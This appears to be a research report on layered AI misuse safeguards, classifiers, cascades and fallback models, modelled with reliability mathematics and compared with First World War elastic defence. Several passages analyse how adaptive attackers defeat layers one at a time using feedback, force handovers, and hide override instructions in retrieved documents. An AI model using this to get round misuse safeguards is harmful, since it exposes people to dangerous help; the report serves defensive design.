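# Layered safeguards that give ground in stages, and how exposed they are when one layer hands over to the next

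## What it means for a safeguard to give ground in stages

Defence in depth means using several layers of protection so that the whole does not fail when one layer does. The idea began as a military tactic. Engineers later applied it to nuclear plants and computer networks, and AI developers now apply it to the safeguards that keep people from misusing their models. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines it for nuclear installations as "layers of overlapping provisions" that compensate for or correct a failure without harm to anyone. In this report, a layer is one safeguard that can stop, weaken or reveal an attack by itself.

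Official definitions agree that there should be more than one layer but differ on much else. Fraunhofer's *Defence in Depth*, the German research organisation's collection of these definitions, includes one from Oman that requires only multiple layers to guard against the failure of a single component. Another, from the US standards institute NIST, places "variable barriers" across people, technology and operations. CIS's *Defense-in-Depth*, a guide from the Center for Internet Security, recommends layers because no single measure stops every threat. EBSCO's *Defense in depth (computing)*, an encyclopedia entry, adds that layers slow an attacker down, giving the defender time to detect the attack and respond.

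It is harder to find out how much a further layer adds. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth." The usual claim is that if layer $i$ misses an attack with probability $m_i$, and the layers fail independently, the attack gets through with probability $\prod_i m_i$. Three layers that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in a thousand. But if all three miss the same attacks for the same reason, together they still miss one in ten. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it explains why the IAEA treats the independent effectiveness of each level as a necessary element of the whole design. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on software pipelines in which AI models write, defend and test the code, argues that defence in depth depends on independence and warns that redundancy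 does not guarantee it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) raises the same worry about AI safety techniques. Developers have to combine them because no single one makes a system safe enough, but the combined techniques may fail in the same ways.

### Stepping down instead of stopping

If a single password protects a database, anyone who learns it can read, copy and delete everything, so one breach ends all the protection. The database could instead let the password open only single records, require a second person's approval for bulk exports, and switch entirely to read-only mode when the log shows odd activity. A thief with the password could still open single records but would need another breach for each further gain, and the owner would lose the use of the database a piece at a time instead of all at once.

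The read-only mode is a staged fallback, which is a planned step down to a more restricted or less capable mode when a layer fails or fires. Choosing that mode beforehand matters as much as switching to it. According to UpGuard's *SC-24*, a vendor's summary of a NIST security control, the operator must choose a "known state" for each component in advance, such as a locked-down configuration, a read-only mode or a shutdown that preserves the logs.

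Failover is similar to giving ground in stages, but the system loses no function because the backup does the whole job. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) gives the example of a power grid where a second AI controller takes over instantly when an attack or a fault compromises the first. The example assumes that the switch takes no time and that whatever compromised the first controller won't also compromise the second. Designers of a real system would have to show that both assumptions hold.

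Somebody also has to decide what happens when a safeguard stops working altogether. A safeguard fails closed if it then blocks everything, and fails open if it lets everything through. In a power cut, an electric lock on a vault should fail closed and one on a fire exit should fail open. NIST's glossary makes a similar distinction. Its *fail secure* entry describes a shutdown that keeps the system in its secure state, although the failure may still damage something; its *fail safe* entry describes one that prevents damage to data, property or life, although the failure may still compromise security. Both entries refer to a third term, fail soft, which engineers use for dropping inessential functions and keeping the rest, and which includes staged fallback.

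AI services can fail open without anyone intending it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a case at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, where chats continued without the filter. Anthropic later used one of its models to check every human turn from the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from red-teaming (authorised attempts to break a safeguard in order to measure it). Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The gap seems to have done little harm, but Anthropic could establish that only by reviewing the transcripts afterwards.

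### One request, followed through the layers

A physician and a poisoner might both ask the same question about a toxin. Anthropic has published enough about its own safeguards for a reader to follow such a question through them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term defence in depth for a set of mechanisms that are each imperfect alone but together make a model "very difficult to misuse".

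The first safeguard is the model itself. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that training teaches the model to decline help with harmful illegal activities and to tell these apart from sensitive topics that deserve an answer. The model can draw on the whole conversation when deciding whether to refuse, and it refuses within its reply, so the user loses one answer. The weakness is that the safeguard and the thing it guards are the same software, so a prompt that misleads the model about a question's purpose can also prevent it from refusing. A prompting method that gets a model past its safeguards is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests.

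Outside the model stand classifiers, separate automated systems that judge whether a request or reply is harmful. The cheapest is the activation probe, which reads the model's internal states instead of its text. As the model works through each token (a word or part of one) it computes a long list of numbers, its activations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, start from the simplest possible probe, which estimates the probability of harm at token $t$ as

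$$p_t = \sigma(W^{\top}\psi_t + b).$$

Here $\psi_t$ holds the activations, $W$ holds their weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. During training, the sum is averaged over a run of neighbouring tokens so that one odd word cannot get a whole exchange flagged. The probe adds almost no computation because it reuses activations the model has already computed, and it can score the reply as the model writes it.

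When this probe fires in the system that Cunningham and colleagues built, it sends the exchange to a stronger check. It cannot refuse on its own, so the user loses nothing and doesn't notice. This arrangement is called a cascade, in which a first check that takes little computing decides what goes to a stronger second check. It saves a great deal of computing. In an earlier version that used a small language model instead of the probe, only about 10% of traffic went to the second stage.

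The saving weakens protection in a way the word "layered" tends to hide, because a harmful exchange that the first check passes never reaches the second. If two independent checks each see everything and each miss one attack in ten, one attack in a hundred gets through. If the same checks run as a cascade, 19 in a hundred get through, because an attacker needs to fool only one of them. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first stage of that earlier version to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and left the second stage to clear the harmless exchanges flagged along with them.

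The stronger check may be an exchange classifier, which evaluates the reply together with the request that produced it. It processes the request first and then the reply in small batches as the tokens appear, so it can block the answer before it starts or stop it partway through. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks on its recent models cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. Text the user never typed can therefore trigger a check.

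If the classifier is wrong at this point, it blocks a user whose request was harmless. Developers deliberately accept some of these false positives. Anthropic blocks a band of probably harmless requests, called the safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. The physician's question about the toxin may well fall within this margin. Anthropic also has a milder option than blocking, which is to add instructions to the model's prompt in real time to steer the reply.

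After a block, the service may pass the same question to a less capable fallback model, which answers in place of the main one. This keeps the service running at reduced capability. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the fallback is a weaker model because it cannot offer a malicious user as much help. Because this layer relies on the model lacking the dangerous ability, rather than on recognising harm as every earlier layer does, it offers some protection even if the weaker model answers in full, provided that the developer has measured that model's abilities correctly. The fallback model also has its own safeguards and may refuse. Some requests get no fallback. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning outright, and its guide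 for developers shows that software calling the model directly receives a refusal unless the developer has set up fallback separately.

Once a response is sent, whichever model wrote it, the remaining layers can only help detect what happened or limit what comes next. The quickest of them runs right after each response. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) ask the model that replied to briefly assess the safety of the conversation. With one model, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures leave out harm that both missed, because the test used the classifier's flags as its reference.

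Slower reviews cover more activity. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for each account, which can expose patterns that look harmful only in aggregate. For example, forty questions about a toxin over a month, each going a step further than the last, may be significant even if any one of them means little. This kind of review reduces users' privacy somewhat because it requires keeping logs. For customers without a zero-retention arrangement, Anthropic keeps data for 30 days for safety monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

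If the pattern looks bad enough, Anthropic warns the account holder or, in severe cases, terminates the account. Termination cuts one user off from the whole service. An attacker can try to return under another name, and Anthropic maintains separate defences against fraudulent accounts.

The last step is to withdraw the model from all users. This step depends on information from outside the conversation, such as a researcher's report or a government order. On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing two new models, Anthropic suspended both. The US government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers on a way past one model's safeguards, and had imposed export controls that barred access by foreign nationals. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, including the many users the controls did not cover. Access began to return at the end of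 the month.

### Checks on one request, and modes entered in turn

People call this arrangement layered, although it combines two structures that fail differently. The trained refusal, the probe and the classifier all check the same request at nearly the same time. The full model, the fallback model and the withdrawn model are modes, so a conversation is in one at a time and something has to trigger the move to the next.

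Nuclear Engineering International lists five levels in the IAEA's nuclear safety scheme. The first is meant to prevent deviations from normal operation, the second to detect and control them, the third to prevent damage to the reactor core, the fourth to limit the accident, and the fifth to limit its radiological consequences. The later levels matter only once the earlier ones have failed.

When several checks screen the same request, their failures are hard to notice because a missed attack looks like ordinary traffic, and they all fail together if one trick works on every check. For that reason, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety for AI systems that act on a user's behalf, argues that layers complement each other and cannot be substituted for one another. A safeguard that steps down through a sequence of modes fails at the triggers that switch between them. A trigger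 may never fire, or it may fire so easily that an attacker can force the switch. The lower mode may also lack a protection that the higher one had.

In an AI service, the modes also depend on the checks. The fallback model answers only after a classifier has fired, so the full model answers any attack that the checks miss.

The fallback may not prevent any misuse. The best argument for it is that when the classifier raises a false alarm, a weaker answer annoys a legitimate user less than no answer does. Anthropic's launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, called it "a far better experience than an outright refusal". If false alarms are less disruptive, the developer can tolerate more of them and set the classifier to catch more. Anthropic did launch its model in June with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a weaker one. But in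 the same account, Anthropic said the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while the safeguards improved. A staged fallback may well reduce harm compared with a plain refusal, but it may add some compared with a later release, because the more capable model is in public hands sooner.

### Where protection passes from one layer to the next

A transition is any point where protection passes from one layer to another. This report groups transitions into three kinds, using its own classification rather than a standard one.

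A boundary is the division between two checks that each see only part of the exchange. At a parcel counter, one clerk inspects the customer's identity card and another fetches the parcel. If neither compares the two names, the wrong person can leave with the parcel even though both clerks did their jobs properly. An earlier generation of Anthropic's safeguards had such a boundary between a classifier for the request and another that read only the reply. Cunningham and colleagues found harmful exchanges that passed both, and replaced the pair with an exchange classifier.

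A handover is the switch from one mode, model or operator to another while a task is running. When the night nurse takes over a ward, the day nurse has to pass on what they know about a patient's allergy. An AI service performs a handover whenever it moves a conversation to the fallback model partway through.

A safeguard change is the period in which people patch, retrain, withdraw or restore a safeguard. The system may go without the safeguard for a while, and the new version may have faults that the old one did not. After the June suspension, Anthropic deployed a retrained classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. In August it retrained its biology classifier to be less strict, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Each change alters what gets through, so a red-team result from before the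 change describes a system that is no longer running.

To test whether yielding in stages reduces harm, we need to compare it with the same service when it simply refuses, and ideally with no release at all. To test whether transitions are weaker than the layers they join, we need to compare how often an attack succeeds at the transition with how often it succeeds against each layer alone. The choice of attacker matters a great deal here, because accidents coincide with a brief handover only by chance, while an adaptive attacker, one who changes the attack in response to what the defence does, can look for the handover or cause it.

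## What probability models predict about layers and transitions

Engineers developed most of the probability math for layered safeguards to deal with machines that break by accident, and it isn't obvious that it also applies to planned attacks. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, argue that it does. The attacker may know exactly what they are doing, but the system's owner doesn't know who will attack next or how, and a probability describes the owner's uncertainty. Littlewood and Strigini concede that attacks differ from accidents in one way. Once an attacker finds a hole, intruders may use it heavily until somebody closes it, so a miss rate describes new attacks and is little help in predicting repeats of one that has already worked.

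### Independent layers and shared causes

Suppose an attack has to get past three layers, and write $F_i$ for the event that layer $i$ misses it. However the layers are related, the probability that all three miss is

$$P(F_1 \cap F_2 \cap F_3) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\,P(F_3 \mid F_1 \cap F_2).$$

The second factor is layer 2's miss rate among the attacks that layer 1 missed. If the layers are independent, each conditional probability equals that layer's ordinary miss rate, and the expression reduces to $m_1 m_2 m_3$. This product rule gives a combined miss rate of 0.1% for three layers that each miss 10% of attacks.

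Whether several mediocre layers are safer than one good layer depends on how correlated their failures are. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* compares a single safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, they all fail at once in one in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, they fail in 10% of cases, ten times as often as the single technique.

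We can't tell from the separate miss rates which of these situations we are in. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposed control system for high-risk generative AI, proves that the layers together miss no more than the best single layer misses alone. If three layers each miss 10%, their joint miss rate can be anywhere from zero to 10%, and would be 0.1% if they missed independently.

Reliability engineers often use the beta-factor model to put a number on the overlap. It splits each layer's miss rate $m$ into two parts. A fraction $\beta$ of the misses has a shared cause that defeats every layer at once, and the remaining fraction, $1-\beta$, has causes that affect each layer separately. All $n$ layers miss an attack if the shared cause is present or if the separate causes happen to coincide, so

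$$P(\text{all miss}) \approx \beta m + \big((1-\beta)m\big)^n.$$

With three layers, $m = 10\%$ and $\beta = 20\%$, the first term is 2% and the second is about 0.05%, so roughly 2% of attacks get through, twenty times as many as under the product rule.

Nearly all of the 2.05% joint miss rate comes from the first term, which doesn't depend on the number of layers. A fourth layer would lower the rate only to just over 2.00%, whereas halving $\beta$ would lower it to about 1.1%. Even if only one in a hundred of each layer's misses had a shared cause, the three layers would together miss about 0.2% of attacks, double the product rule's figure.

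Zio (2025), in lecture notes on dependent failures, gives a starker hardware example. If fifteen parallel components each failed independently with probability 0.2, they would all fail together with a probability of about $0.3 \times 10^{-10}$. But they share a power supply that fails with probability $10^{-5}$, so the actual probability that all fail is about 300,000 times higher. Components beyond the first seven or eight add almost no protection.

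For AI safeguards, Eslamimehr lists training data, base models, definitions of what is harmful, and infrastructure as things that layers may share. If the shared cause occurs with probability at most $\gamma$, and each layer otherwise misses independently with probability at most $\varepsilon_j$, the joint miss rate is at most

$$\gamma + (1-\gamma)\prod_j \varepsilon_j.$$

A developer who wants to guarantee a joint miss rate below some target therefore has to get $\gamma$ below that target first. Improving the individual layers cannot make up for a larger $\gamma$.

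The beta-factor model can also be too pessimistic. According to *Beta Factor Model*, a guide by the software vendor PTC, the model assumes that a common cause makes every component in the group fail. But a disguise that fools two classifiers may leave a third layer unaffected. If the shared cause in our example defeated only two of the three layers, and the third was independent of both, about 0.26% of attacks would get through instead of 2%. The alpha-factor model allows for such partial failures. O'Connor and Mosleh's *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment* describes it as one of the most widely adopted models of common-cause failure, supported by a database of failures at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). An NRC report still warns that uncertainties in the modelling could lead analysts to overestimate the potential for common-cause failure.

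The choice of formula can matter as much as the estimate that goes into it. *CivicShield* (2026), a framework for protecting government chatbots, interpolates between the independent product and the miss rate of the worst layer:

$$P = P_{\text{independent}}^{\,1-\rho} \times P_{\text{worst}}^{\,\rho}.$$

Here $\rho$ runs from 0 (full independence) to 1 (complete correlation). With three layers at 10% and $\rho = 0.2$, the result is about 0.25%, an eighth of what the beta-factor model gives with $\beta = 0.2$. The two parameters differ in meaning, even though either setting might be described as "20% dependence". An investigator can estimate $\beta$ by sorting failures by cause, because it is a share of actual failures, while $\rho$ only sets a position between two extremes on a logarithmic scale. *CivicShield* calls the interpolation a heuristic and also offers a bound based on the beta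 factor.

With only two layers, no heuristic is necessary. Eslamimehr gives the exact joint miss rate as

$$m_1 m_2 + \rho_{12}\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)},$$

where $\rho_{12}$ is now the ordinary statistical correlation between the two layers' misses. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites measured correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 between pairs of jailbreak defences. At those values, two layers that each miss 10% would together miss between 3.7% and 7.8% of attacks, instead of 1%.

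### Why separate checks miss the same attacks

Two layers can have different code, different training data and different developers and still fail together, simply because some attacks are harder to catch than others. Littlewood and Strigini show this for two systems that detect intruders on a network. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that the next attack is $x$, and let $\theta_A(x)$ and $\theta_B(x)$ be the probabilities that systems A and B miss it. Even if A and B fail independently on each particular attack, over all attacks

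$$P(\text{both miss}) = \sum_x P(x)\,\theta_A(x)\,\theta_B(x) = Q_A Q_B + \operatorname{cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B),$$

where $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are their average miss rates. The covariance is positive when the attacks that A tends to miss are also the ones B tends to miss. In some software experiments, Littlewood and Strigini report, the covariance dwarfed the product.

Suppose again that three layers each miss 10% of attacks on average, but that nine attacks in ten are easy to catch and one is hard. Each layer misses 5% of the easy attacks and 55% of the hard ones. Then 0.0125% of the easy attacks get past all three layers, compared with 16.6% of the hard ones. Overall, about 1.7% of attacks get through, seventeen times the 0.1% given by the product rule, even though no layer shares a fault with any other.

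An adaptive attacker can succeed much more than 1.7% of the time. The weights $P(x)$ describe how often each kind of attack occurs, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that attackers control this mix. An attacker who works out which attacks are hard to detect can send only those and succeed 16.6% of the time. The average over all attacks is irrelevant against this attacker, so the defender needs to know the highest joint miss rate for any attack the attacker can make.

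Experiments with redundant software suggest that this kind of dependence is common. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recounts a study by Knight and Leveson in which programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. It attributes this to people with similar training making similar mistakes in the same hard places. It also describes work by Nogueira and colleagues, who found a similar pattern in code written by twelve AI models. A majority vote among five of the implementations improved reliability, but by less than half as much as independent failures would have allowed. Littlewood and Strigini stress that systems built from several versions were much more reliable on average than single versions. Correlated failure is therefore a reason to distrust the product rule, but layering can still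 improve reliability.

Dependence between layers can even help the defender. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of attack. Layer A misses 19% of the first kind and 1% of the second, and layer B does the reverse. Each layer still misses 10% on average, but together they miss only 0.19% of either kind, compared with 1% under independence. The attacker gains nothing by changing the mix, because both kinds get through at the same rate. Littlewood and Strigini call this "tailored diversity" and conclude that a buyer choosing two detectors shouldn't automatically pick the two with the best individual scores. The second detector should be strong where the first is weak, and choosing it requires separate test results for each kind of attack.

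A layer does nothing against attacks it cannot detect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* illustrates this with an insurance company's AI assistant, using assumed detection rates. When a user types an instruction to override the assistant's rules, the model refuses 60% of the time, a classifier on the input catches 70% and a filter on the output catches 50%, so only 6% of such attacks get past all three. If the attacker instead hides the instruction in a document that the assistant retrieves, the input classifier barely helps, because it doesn't check retrieved text. Adding it to the model lowers the success rate from 80% to 76%, and the output filter lowers it to 42%. A separate model that reads the untrusted documents first, and has no permission to take actions, brings the rate down to 4.2%. Attempts to retrieve records without permission get past the model, the input classifier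 and the output filter every time, and only access control on each document stops most of them.

### Two ways of connecting two checks

In all these calculations, any one layer could stop the attack. A cascade instead blocks a request only if the first check flags it and the second confirms. Let the two checks catch shares $c_1$ and $c_2$ of harmful requests and wrongly flag shares $f_1$ and $f_2$ of harmless ones, with independent errors. If either check can block a request on its own, the system misses $(1-c_1)(1-c_2)$ of the harmful requests and blocks $1-(1-f_1)(1-f_2)$ of the harmless ones. The cascade misses $1-c_1c_2$ of the harmful requests and blocks $f_1f_2$ of the harmless ones.

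The table gives the results when each check catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The last two columns show the results if both checks make exactly the same mistakes.

| Arrangement | Harmful requests missed, independent errors | Harmless requests blocked, independent errors | Harmful requests missed, identical errors | Harmless requests blocked, identical errors |
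|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either check may block | 0.25% | 1.99% | 5% | 1% |
| Cascade | 9.75% | 0.01% | 5% | 1% |

With independent errors, the cascade misses 39 times as many attacks as a system in which either check may block, but it wrongly blocks only about 1/200 as many harmless requests. Suppose a service receives a million harmless requests for every hundred harmful ones. If either check may block, the service wrongly blocks 19,900 requests and misses an average of 0.25 attacks. The cascade wrongly blocks 100 requests and misses about ten attacks. Letting either check block would therefore produce about 2,100 extra false positives for each extra attack it stopped. That could be well worth accepting to prevent help with a biological weapon, but absurd for mild profanity. The ratio also depends on how rare attacks are, which the developer may not know.

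If the checks make identical mistakes, the second one adds nothing and both arrangements perform like a single check. Overlapping misses hurt the arrangement in which either check may block, but they help the cascade, since an attack that both checks would miss counts only once against it. Overlapping false positives help the first arrangement and hurt the cascade, and they seem likely in practice. For example, a physician's question about a toxin may look dangerous to both checks for the same reason. The cascade would then clear far fewer harmless requests than the 0.01% figure suggests.

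Designers can recover part of the cascade's loss by making its first check very sensitive, as Anthropic did. If the first check catches 99.9% of harmful requests and flags 10% of harmless ones, and the second is unchanged, the cascade misses 5.1% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless ones. A more sensitive first check can't bring the miss rate below 5%, because a cascade never catches more than its second check would alone. The 99.9% also may not hold against an adaptive attacker, who can look for the few harmful requests that the first check passes.

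The same trade-off appears when the second check is a person. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) models three automated detectors, any of which can raise an alert, followed by a human analyst who confirms or dismisses it. Together, the detectors catch 98.4% of attacks but raise an alert on 14.3% of harmless events. The analyst confirms 90% of the real attacks and 5% of the false alarms they review. When the analyst reviews only 12% of alerts and the system acts on the rest automatically, it acts on 97.1% of attacks and 12.6% of harmless events. When the analyst reviews every alert, these figures fall to 88.5% and 0.7%.

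Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that the best amount of review lies somewhere between none and all. Their equations support this only if false alarms do harm, because in the model every additional review lowers detection. That harm may be large, since they assume that 2% of events are attacks, so almost nine in ten alerts are false before any review. The result also assumes, generously, that the detectors fail independently and that automatic action always succeeds when nobody reviews the alert. If an attacker can disable the automatic response, as the paper acknowledges, more human review becomes worthwhile.

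### What feedback is worth to an attacker

A low miss rate per attempt gives limited protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the attacker has an even chance of at least one success after 693 attempts. At the 2.05% that the beta-factor model gave, 34 attempts are enough. These numbers assume that the attacker is never stopped and learns nothing from failed attempts. An attacker who does learn can need far fewer attempts than either miss rate implies.

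A combination lock with two dials shows why. If each dial has 100 positions and the lock opens only when both are right, a thief may need as many as 10,000 tries. If each dial clicks at the right number, the thief can solve them one after the other in at most 200. The same reasoning applies to two independent layers that each yield to one try in 100. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attack succeeded needs an average of

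$$\frac{1}{0.01 \times 0.01} = 10{,}000$$

tries to pass both at once. An attacker who can tell when one layer has yielded, and can keep that part of the solution while working on the other, needs an average of $100 + 100 = 200$.

The gap widens with every layer. Three layers of this kind would take a million tries to beat together but only 300 to beat one at a time. In general, $N$ layers that each yield with probability $p$ take $1/p^N$ tries without feedback and $N/p$ with it, so with feedback the tries for each layer are added rather than multiplied. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar effect for an attacker who has to guess a different password for each of $N$ servers. The attacker learns immediately when a guess works, so the extra servers multiply the effort only by $N$. If all the servers share a hidden defect, the extra ones add hardly any effort.

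The figure of 200 rests on three assumptions that favour the attacker: the attacker can tell which layer stopped an attack, the layers stay the same throughout the search, and whatever defeats the first layer still works after the attack is changed to defeat the second. The third assumption fails for some pairs of layers, because the change that gets past one makes the attack more visible to the other. A defender can undermine the other two by responding in the same way whichever layer fires, or by changing the layers during the search.

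A defender can also limit the number of attempts, for example by closing an account after 50 failures. An attacker without feedback then has about a 0.5% chance of passing both layers before the account closes, while one whose feedback lets them solve the layers separately has about a 9% chance. Closing accounts helps in both cases, but the attacker with feedback is still 18 times as likely to succeed, and may be able to open another account and continue from the partial solution.

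Staged fallback makes it harder to hide which layer fired. An attacker who sees the notice that a weaker model has taken over learns that a classifier fired. After a plain refusal, they might not have known whether the classifier or the model had stopped them. We can't estimate from the probability models how much an attacker gains from this, since that depends on whether the notice helps them defeat the layers one at a time.

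### Breaches during a handover

Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring detectors separately under different operating conditions, such as heavy and light network load, because the same detector may miss more attacks in one than in the other. We can adapt their formula to handovers by treating "during a handover" and "at any other time" as two conditions. The figures below are invented for illustration.

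Let a share $h$ of traffic be in a handover, and let attacks succeed at rate $b_H$ during handovers and $b_0$ at other times. If attacks arrive without regard to handovers, the overall breach rate is

$$b = h\,b_H + (1-h)\,b_0,$$

and handovers account for a share $h\,b_H / b$ of all breaches. Suppose 1% of traffic is in a handover, with a breach rate of 3% there and 0.1% elsewhere. The overall rate is then $0.03\% + 0.099\% = 0.129\%$. Handovers cause about 23% of the breaches, although they cover only 1% of the traffic.

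An attacker who can trigger a handover on every attempt succeeds 3% of the time, about 23 times the average rate. One who triggers a handover in only one attempt out of ten still succeeds 0.39% of the time, three times the average.

The defender's priorities also depend on the kind of attacker. Suppose the developer can either make handovers as safe as the rest of the service or halve the breach rate everywhere else. If attacks arrive at random, fixing handovers cuts breaches by 22%, while improving the rest of the service cuts them by 38%. If the attacker can trigger handovers at will, fixing handovers cuts the attacker's success rate from 3% to 0.1%, while improving the rest of the service changes nothing. A developer who sets priorities from ordinary traffic logs would choose the wrong fix against an attacker who can trigger handovers.

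The model leaves out the risk an attacker takes by triggering a handover. If a handover happens only when a classifier fires, each handover leaves a record and may bring the account closer to closure. That helps the defender, but perhaps not enough. With these figures, an attacker who gets only five handovers before losing the account has a 14% chance of a breach, compared with 5% for 50 ordinary attempts.

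The 3% is also an assumption, and arithmetic can't show that real handovers are weaker than the layers on either side. They might be stronger. For example, a handover to a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge could have a breach rate below 0.1%. An adaptive attacker would then try to avoid the handover, most easily by keeping the classifier from firing.

Eslamimehr's bound has the same problem if we treat a handover as the shared cause that degrades every layer at once. The bound depends on $\gamma$, the probability of that event, which Eslamimehr suggests estimating from red-team and drift exercises. A developer who counted handovers in ordinary traffic would enter 1%. But the correct value is 100% against someone who can cause a handover whenever they like, and the bound then guarantees nothing.

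## Case histories from war, aviation and nuclear power

Case histories are most useful for showing how a retreat, a switch to manual control or an automatic shutdown made a bad situation better or worse. Nobody knows how often attacks succeed during handovers in general, and we can't work it out from case histories, because investigators study failures closely but hardly anybody counts the handovers that went smoothly. The military cases involve an opponent who could choose when to attack and change methods after a failure, while the aviation and nuclear cases are accidents.

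### The elastic defence of 1917

For the first two years of the First World War, German commanders on the Western Front tried to hold their foremost trenches almost regardless of losses. *The Dynamics of Doctrine* (Lupfer, 1981), a US Army study of German tactics, describes the results on the Somme in 1916. Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of staff, insisted on holding the front line, so commanders crowded it with men, well within range of the Allied guns. The British fired about 1.6 million shells before and during their first assault. Enough Germans survived to inflict very heavy losses on the British infantry, but Germany had fewer men and guns than its enemies and couldn't keep fighting battles in which both sides lost so many men.

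Falkenhayn's successors, Paul von Hindenburg and Erich Ludendorff, issued a new manual in December 1916 that dropped the rule of holding the front line whatever the losses. Defenders were to wear the attacker out while preserving their own strength, and ground mattered only as a means to that end. The method, which historians call elastic defence or elastic defence in depth, divided the battlefield into three zones.

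An attacking battalion first met the outpost zone, which was 500 to 1,000 metres deep and thinly held. The men there dealt with raids, warned of larger attacks and disrupted them. Under heavy shelling they left their trenches and moved between shell holes, in whatever direction took them out of the fire. Much of the Allied bombardment therefore fell on ground with few people in it.

The battle zone lay behind the outposts and was 1.5 to 3 kilometres deep. Its front edge was the main line of resistance, usually a set of three trench lines. Where the terrain allowed, the Germans dug these on the far side of a slope, where Allied artillery observers couldn't see them. Small strongpoints further back kept firing even after the attackers had passed them. By then the attackers' own barrage, which moved forward on a fixed timetable, had often left them behind. Their telephone wires didn't reach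 this far, and German guns were shelling the ground behind them to cut off reinforcements.

The rearward zone held heavy artillery and the reserves, whose main task was to counterattack. Smaller counterattack forces were further forward, from squads in the outpost zone to companies in the battle zone. A battalion from each regiment waited behind them, and where the high command expected a major attack, it often placed a division behind the one in the line. The best time to counterattack was during the short period of confusion before the attackers had dug in. If the first counterattack failed, the Germans shelled the lost position and spent a few days preparing a second counterattack.

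The German defence was a staged fallback that became stronger with each step back, while the attacker became weaker. An AI service that switches to a weaker model lacks that advantage, but in both cases each further step should gain the attacker less than the one before.

### Handing over a battlefield

The German army decided in advance who would command when a counterattack brought fresh troops into ground that another unit already held. According to Lupfer, the commander of the forward battalion kept control of everyone fighting in the sector, including reinforcements led by a more senior officer. The same rule applied to divisions. Regimental and corps headquarters supplied the battle but did not direct it, so fewer people had to agree before anyone moved. A reserve division also sent liaison officers ahead, and sometimes shared a headquarters with the division it would support. The doctrine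 forbade commanders to wait for permission before launching an immediate counterattack, because late ones had too often failed.

Withdrawing is harder to organise than advancing. In a rearward passage of lines, one force withdraws through another that is already in position. For a while, both forces crowd the same ground. The withdrawing troops are moving instead of fighting, and because they are between the defenders and the enemy, the defenders may have to hold their fire or risk shooting their own side. The obvious precautions are to agree beforehand on routes, recognition signals and the point at which the second force takes over responsibility.

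The Germans never fully agreed whether troops should withdraw. Cowan (2019), in *The Introduction of New German Defensive Tactics in 1916-1917*, compared the first edition of the defensive manual with other orders from the same winter. The manual allowed defenders to withdraw temporarily from the forward lines, provided they had recaptured them by the end of the battle. But in January 1917 the high command also circulated a report in which the First Army, which had fought on the Somme, repeated an order to resist to the death if necessary. Under new infantry regulations issued in February, squads had to hold out to the last man. A soldier trying to follow all three documents could not have known whether to withdraw or hold his position when the enemy broke in beside him.

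Supporters of a strict order to hold had a reasonable case. Fritz von Lossberg, the First Army's chief of staff and one of Germany's best defensive tacticians, feared that many small units moving at once would be too chaotic to control. Others worried that hastily trained recruits would use permission to withdraw as an excuse to leave. By the end of 1917, Cowan reports, the high command had found a compromise. Only commanders were to consider giving up ground, and they should tell their troops just to prepare to hold their positions. This kept the fallback available and reduced the temptation to use it early, but it meant that men in the front line might have to carry out a withdrawal they hadn't expected.

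The army also had to manage a slower kind of handover. On the Somme, an infantry division lasted about two weeks on average before another had to relieve it, and each new division arrived knowing little about the local ground. Cowan describes how corps headquarters stopped moving with their divisions and stayed in one place, where they ran the fixed defences, much of the artillery and the supply network. The First Army gave each incoming division a folder of standing orders with pages that staff could easily replace when an order changed, and the army commander or his chief of staff briefed the new arrivals in person. Most of what the defenders knew about a sector therefore stayed there when the troops left.

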